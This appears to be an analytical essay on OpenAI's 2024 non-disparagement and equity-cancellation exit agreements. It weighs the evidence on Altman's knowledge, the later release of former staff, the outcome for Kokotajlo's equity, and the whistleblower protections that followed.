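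Much of the reaction treated Altman's signature as settling whether he knew about the provisions. Gizmodo reported that the documents "suggest Altman did know". The Deep Dive's *Sam Altman Claims Ignorance on Equity Clawbacks But Data Says Otherwise* quotes a note that X users attached to his post, which asserted that the senior leadership, including Altman, were "very much aware" of the provisions. That assertion goes beyond the evidence. Business Insider was more careful, writing that the Vox story "questions" his claim and reporting that he had signed the document.

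Before publishing, Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have entered the Aestas agreement without Altman's knowledge, and OpenAI did not directly answer. The company also did not respond when asked whether Altman's signature contradicted his post. Kwon sent an apology for "the distress this has caused great people who have worked hard for us" and said the company was working to fix the problem. That evening OpenAI sent a fuller apology and announced changes to its exit papers, but still did not say who had known what.

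The documents are therefore stronger evidence that Altman was negligent than that he lied. He was responsible for an agreement he had signed, and he partly conceded this when he wrote that he should have known about the provision. Proving that he did know would require an email, a meeting note or a witness who had discussed it with him before the spring of 2024, and Vox published no such evidence.

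### The declaration, the compilation and the trial

In April 2025, former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov accused Altman of lying to staff about what he had known of the exit agreements and his own part in them. Markov made the accusation in a three-page declaration in the lawsuit that Elon Musk, another co-founder, had brought against OpenAI for abandoning its nonprofit mission. He attached the declaration when twelve former employees, including Kokotajlo, asked the court to accept a brief opposing the company's plan to restructure. Goldman (2025) reported the accusation in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*, along with Markov's description of Altman as "a person of low integrity."

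Markov's main evidence was a staff meeting. In Futurism's retelling, Altman told employees there that he had not known the clause existed, and Vox published the documents with his signature immediately afterwards. If the retelling is accurate, it is harder to argue that Altman was only denying that he knew how human resources used the clause.

Markov could report firsthand what Altman told employees, but he inferred that Altman was lying. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them* quotes him as writing that "this course of events", meaning the denial and the appearance of the signed documents, "led me to believe" it. The published excerpts describe no conversation in which Altman showed earlier knowledge of the clause. The headline attributes the accusation to former employees in general, though the words are Markov's.

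Markov had interests on both sides. He had moved to Anthropic, a competitor, but he told Goldman that much of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he could lose a lot of money if Musk won. He also said publicly that the filing had nothing to do with supporting Musk. In its statement, OpenAI discussed the restructuring and noted that some of the former employees now worked at Anthropic, but it did not comment directly on Markov's allegations about Altman. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, later refused to accept the brief because it made factual assertions and did not help her with the legal questions then before her, so she did not rule on whether Markov was right.

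In June 2025, two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, released *The OpenAI Files* (2025), a large collection of documents, press reports and statements by former staff. The Tech Oversight Project's announcement, *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025), lists attempts to silence criticism through "threats to vested equity" among the collection's findings. The collection's front page supports this with a passage from Piper's first report, which appeared before she had published anything about Altman's signature. Nolan (2025), in *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, observed that the press had already published much of the material. The collection is therefore a useful index, but repeating Piper's reporting does not independently confirm it. OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request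 for comment.

Musk's case reached a jury in the spring of 2026, and Altman's honesty came up repeatedly. Natasha McCauley, one of the directors who had voted to fire him in 2023, said in a recorded deposition that the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Rosie Campbell, who had joined the former employees' brief, testified about OpenAI's turn from research towards products. Piedmont Exedra's account of that day in court does not mention the exit agreements, though the full transcripts may.

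Altman took the stand on 12 May and rejected testimony that depicted him as dishonest (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). Six days later the jury found for OpenAI because Musk had sued too late. The verdict did not settle whether Altman had known about the threat to vested equity.

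## The release of former staff and what became of the equity

On Thursday 23 May 2024, the day after Vox's second report, OpenAI wrote to its former employees about their units. It acknowledged that when they left they "may have been informed" that they had to sign a general release with a non-disparagement clause to keep their vested units, according to a CNBC report excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Releases Former Employees From Controversial Exit Agreements*. It said that, whether or not they had signed, "OpenAI has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) quoted that sentence and reported that OpenAI had also told current staff.

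The memo's phrase "may have been informed" was a mild description of a letter that called the release "required". But the memo went further than Altman's post five days earlier by also protecting people who had signed the agreement and might later break it.

OpenAI also told former staff that it would not enforce the non-disparagement clause or the non-solicitation clause, which is a promise not to lure away a company's people or business. It said it would drop the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers. Quartz quoted a spokesperson as saying the company was "incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now".

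### Who was released, and how firmly

When OpenAI released former staff, it made an exception for anyone whose non-disparagement clause was mutual, meaning that the company had also promised not to disparage them. Someone who had bargained for that protection might want to keep it. In the discussion under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, Piper wrote that the exception applied to Sutskever and probably to the leaders of Anthropic, a rival company founded by former OpenAI staff. Jacob Hilton, a former employee whom OpenAI had released, guessed that it covered only the people who had left to start Anthropic and perhaps a few others.

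Some readers doubted that OpenAI had released everyone else. *Non-Disparagement Canaries* counted more than 500 people who might have signed and only five who had publicly reported a release. OpenAI could in theory have sent releases to its less prominent former staff, received favorable coverage, and left out the people whose criticism would hurt it most. Anyone left out could not have complained, because the agreement was secret.

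Piper thought this very unlikely. She had been in touch with about half a dozen former employees before the memo, and all of them later told her that OpenAI had released them. She could see nothing they had in common that would explain why OpenAI would release them and not others. Many more had since confirmed that they were released, and nobody had written to her anonymously to say that they were still bound. The only gap she knew of was that people who had signed before 2019 did not reliably receive the email, but OpenAI released them if they asked.

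Former staff also had ordinary reasons to stay quiet about their release. One person who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 received an email that lifted the ban on criticism but still required them to hide that the ban had existed. They felt they couldn't even write "OpenAI released me", so they asked human resources for permission to mention it, and got it. Others may not have bothered to ask. Hilton added that most people don't want to be associated with a controversy, and that many didn't want to criticise their old employer anyway. Piper's evidence is informal, but it is better than an inference from how few people posted about their release.

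It is less clear how firmly the emails bound OpenAI. The company told some recipients that it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement", an intention it could later change. It told others that it was releasing them only from the non-disparagement and non-solicitation clauses. A former employee who had moved to METR, an organisation that tests AI models, pointed out that the original agreement could be modified only in writing signed by both parties, and an email from human resources did not meet that requirement. Critics added that former staff had given OpenAI nothing in return for its new promise, so a court might not hold the company to it.

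That last objection is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI had given nothing new in exchange for the promise of silence either. OpenAI would also have had a hard time suing a former employee for speaking after telling former staff and the press that people were free to speak. Hilton thought some legal ambiguity and ways to retaliate remained, but expected OpenAI to clear them up. The METR employee thought a lawsuit over reasonable criticism would have been "totally against OpenAI's interests" whatever the contract said.

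The memo left the confidentiality agreements in place, so former staff were now in roughly the position Kokotajlo had been in since he refused to sign. For him, the important part of the memo was its promise about the units.

### Selling and donating the units

OpenAI could keep that promise and still leave former staff with units they could never sell. It dealt with much of this problem in June, after CNBC reported on the rules for tender offers. CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* describes a document the company shared through its equity software. Current and former staff would have the same sales limit, and people who had joined competitors could sell in the same tender as other former employees. OpenAI also wrote that it would not enforce any provision forcing holders to sell their equity back at "fair market value", and that it would revise its contracts accordingly.

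OpenAI would still give current staff priority over former staff if holders wanted to sell more than investors had agreed to buy. CNBC reported no change to the manager's power under the Aestas agreement to choose who took part in a sale, so equal treatment seems to have depended on company policy rather than a contractual right.

Former employees sold shares in later rounds. Goldman (2024) reported that in December 2024 about 400 current and former staff were due to sell shares to the Japanese investment group SoftBank at $210 each. According to Fortune (2025), a sale planned for 2025 was open to current and former employees who had spent at least two years at the company. The Currency's *How a job at OpenAI became the greatest lottery ticket* reports that more than 600 of them sold $6.6 billion worth of shares in October 2025, and that about 75 sold the maximum of $30 million each.

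OpenAI took longer to allow donations of equity to charity. It had let staff donate in 2021 and 2022 and then stopped. After the SoftBank sale, it told employees to expect another donation round but put it on hold indefinitely, according to *OpenAI is finally letting employees donate their equity to charity*. It reopened donations in 2025, and Field reported in *OpenAI Allows Employees to Donate Equity to Charity After Policy Change* that former employees could take part.

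### What happened to Kokotajlo's units

Kokotajlo kept his equity. He came close to saying so in April 2025, when he told Patel that the affair had turned out "better than I expected". When Patel brought up Aschenbrenner's refusal, Kokotajlo said of Aschenbrenner's equity that he understood Aschenbrenner had "just actually lost it", and gave him credit for going through with the refusal. Kokotajlo probably would not have drawn that contrast if he had lost his own equity.

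When a podcast host said in 2026 that Kokotajlo had lost $2 million by refusing to sign, Kokotajlo corrected him: "I got to keep the money." He said that OpenAI's employees had started asking the leadership why it would take away their equity, and that the company had backed down and said he could keep his.

Some of his other recollections in that interview are imprecise. He said the equity was about 80 percent of the family's net worth, whereas in 2024 he had written 85 percent. He also remembered discussing the decision with his wife for "a month or two", although his forum comments show that he had decided within about a month of leaving. But he is unlikely to have misremembered whether he kept the equity. He has had little reason to flatter OpenAI, and his account matches the company's statement that it never cancelled any equity.

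No public statement confirms that he has since sold or donated any units. "The money" could mean units he still owned or cash from a sale. He may have been eligible to sell in December 2024, when OpenAI let certain former employees take part in a sale. His eligibility for the 2025 sale is harder to judge, because it had a two-year minimum and he joined at some point in 2022 and left in April 2024. He told Patel that he had worked at OpenAI for two years, but he may have been rounding.

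If he still holds the units, they are probably worth much more than the usual figures. Buyers valued OpenAI at a little over $80 billion around the time he left, at $157 billion in December 2024, and at $300 billion in a SoftBank purchase completed by August 2025. If his stake had grown in proportion, the $1.7 million he reported in 2024 would have become roughly $3 million and then $6 million. These are upper estimates, because new investment can dilute existing holders' shares.

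### The 60-day reckoning

The dates probably explain how Kokotajlo could "give up" equity that OpenAI never cancelled. Under OpenAI's terms, departing staff lost their units only if they did not sign a release within 60 days. Anyone who left after 24 March 2024 therefore still had time to sign when OpenAI sent its memo on 23 May.

The NZ Herald and Gizmodo both put Kokotajlo's resignation in April, so he had at least eight days left on 23 May. This explanation is an inference, and neither he nor OpenAI has given it.

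On this account, OpenAI withdrew the threat before the loss took effect. Kokotajlo "gave up" the equity in the sense that he chose to let it go. OpenAI also truthfully said that it had not cancelled his units.

As soon as Altman posted his denial on 18 May, people noticed that it seemed to conflict with the claim that Kokotajlo had given up all his equity. *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, a forum post that collected the news as it came in, noted the conflict and added that, for judging OpenAI's integrity, it mattered whether the company had threatened to take people's equity, not whether it had done so. That seems right, and OpenAI's denial did not address whether it had made such threats.

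It is unclear from the dates what happened to anyone who refused earlier. If their 60 days had run out before 23 May, the Aestas agreement would have cancelled their units automatically. Either OpenAI chose not to apply the clause or these people eventually signed. Vox found no cancelled units, but the only other evidence available to outsiders is the company's word.

### How a risk became a loss

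The better accounts leave open whether Kokotajlo lost his equity. The New York Times article in the NZ Herald described him as "prepared to forfeit" all of his vested equity. Patel's introduction describes him as "risking millions". Scott Alexander, a blogger who worked with Kokotajlo on the forecast *AI 2027* and joined him for the interview, said that he had "attempted to sacrifice millions of dollars". OnLabor, a labour-law blog, wrote that OpenAI had "initially" placed conditions on his equity.

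Other accounts drop the qualification. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, interviewed Kokotajlo for its podcast, and two transcripts of the host's introduction differ by one word. In one from 80,000 Hours, his refusal "meant giving up millions of dollars in equity". In the one on the 80,000 Hours web page, it "meant risking giving up" that equity, which is more accurate. An editor may have corrected the introduction for the web page. The host who told Kokotajlo in 2026 that he had lost $2 million said he had read it somewhere.

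In a third version, OpenAI took the units and then returned them. simeon_c wrote in *simeon_c's Shortform* that Piper's reporting had pushed the company to "give back" Kokotajlo's vested units. According to simeon_c, whose post had prompted Kokotajlo to disclose the 85 percent figure, the figure "went quite viral several times" and made Kokotajlo something of a hero on Twitter.

Much of the confusion probably arose because the figure spread while Kokotajlo himself believed the equity was gone. OpenAI's memo came a few days later and applied to hundreds of people, and its general promise to former staff was less memorable than the story of one man giving up most of what his family owned.

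The mistake makes little difference to what the refusal shows about Kokotajlo. Alexander took it as an "incredibly strong sign of honesty and competence", and the evidence for his honesty depends on what Kokotajlo expected when he refused. The mistake matters more for OpenAI, which is accused of carrying out a threat that it withdrew. It also affects how to read Kokotajlo's later criticism. If he still holds units, he stands to gain when OpenAI does well, so he has been criticising the company against his own financial interest.

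A similar headline appeared in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he "gave up his equity to leave the company". Coxon had been there for four months, and he told Axios that equity vested only after six, so he lost it under the ordinary rule for unvested equity. Kokotajlo had already earned his units and could have kept them by signing the exit agreement. Coxon still gave up something valuable, since he could have stayed two more months for it to vest. He pointed out that he no longer had anything to gain by talking up Anthropic's valuation. He still holds equity in OpenAI, his previous employer.

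### The "Right to Warn" letter and whistleblower law

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after the memo, Kokotajlo helped publish an open letter known as "A Right to Warn". The former OpenAI employees who signed by name included Hilton, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. Kokotajlo said that several current employees signed anonymously because they feared retaliation. One current and one former employee of Google DeepMind also signed.

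The signatories asked AI companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements, to set up an anonymous process for raising safety concerns, and to "support a culture of open criticism". They also objected to broad confidentiality agreements, which OpenAI had not lifted. They wrote that these agreements prevented them from voicing concerns to anyone except "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". OpenAI replied that it already had ways for employees to raise concerns, including an anonymous hotline.

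Lawrence Lessig, a legal scholar who represented the group without charge, told the New York Times that whistleblower protections typically apply to reports of illegal activity. An employee who thinks a company is taking dangerous but legal risks may therefore have no protection, and many of Kokotajlo's concerns were about such risks.

In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, that OpenAI's agreements had unlawfully discouraged staff from reporting to the authorities. Among other things, they objected to a requirement that employees give up any whistleblower award, which also appears in the 2024 release. Five senators wrote to the company the same month about its treatment of employees who raise concerns. On 1 August Altman posted that OpenAI had voided the non-disparagement terms and the provisions that allowed it to cancel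 vested equity. In earlier emails, the company had said only that it did not intend to enforce them.

California has since filled part of the gap that Lessig described. SB 53, a state law on advanced AI that took effect in January 2026, protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, even if the company has broken no law. It also bars developers from using contracts to prevent such reports. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, that proposed similar protection nationwide. SB 53 covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks, and it protects reports to the authorities or within the company, but not the disclosure of confidential information to a newspaper.
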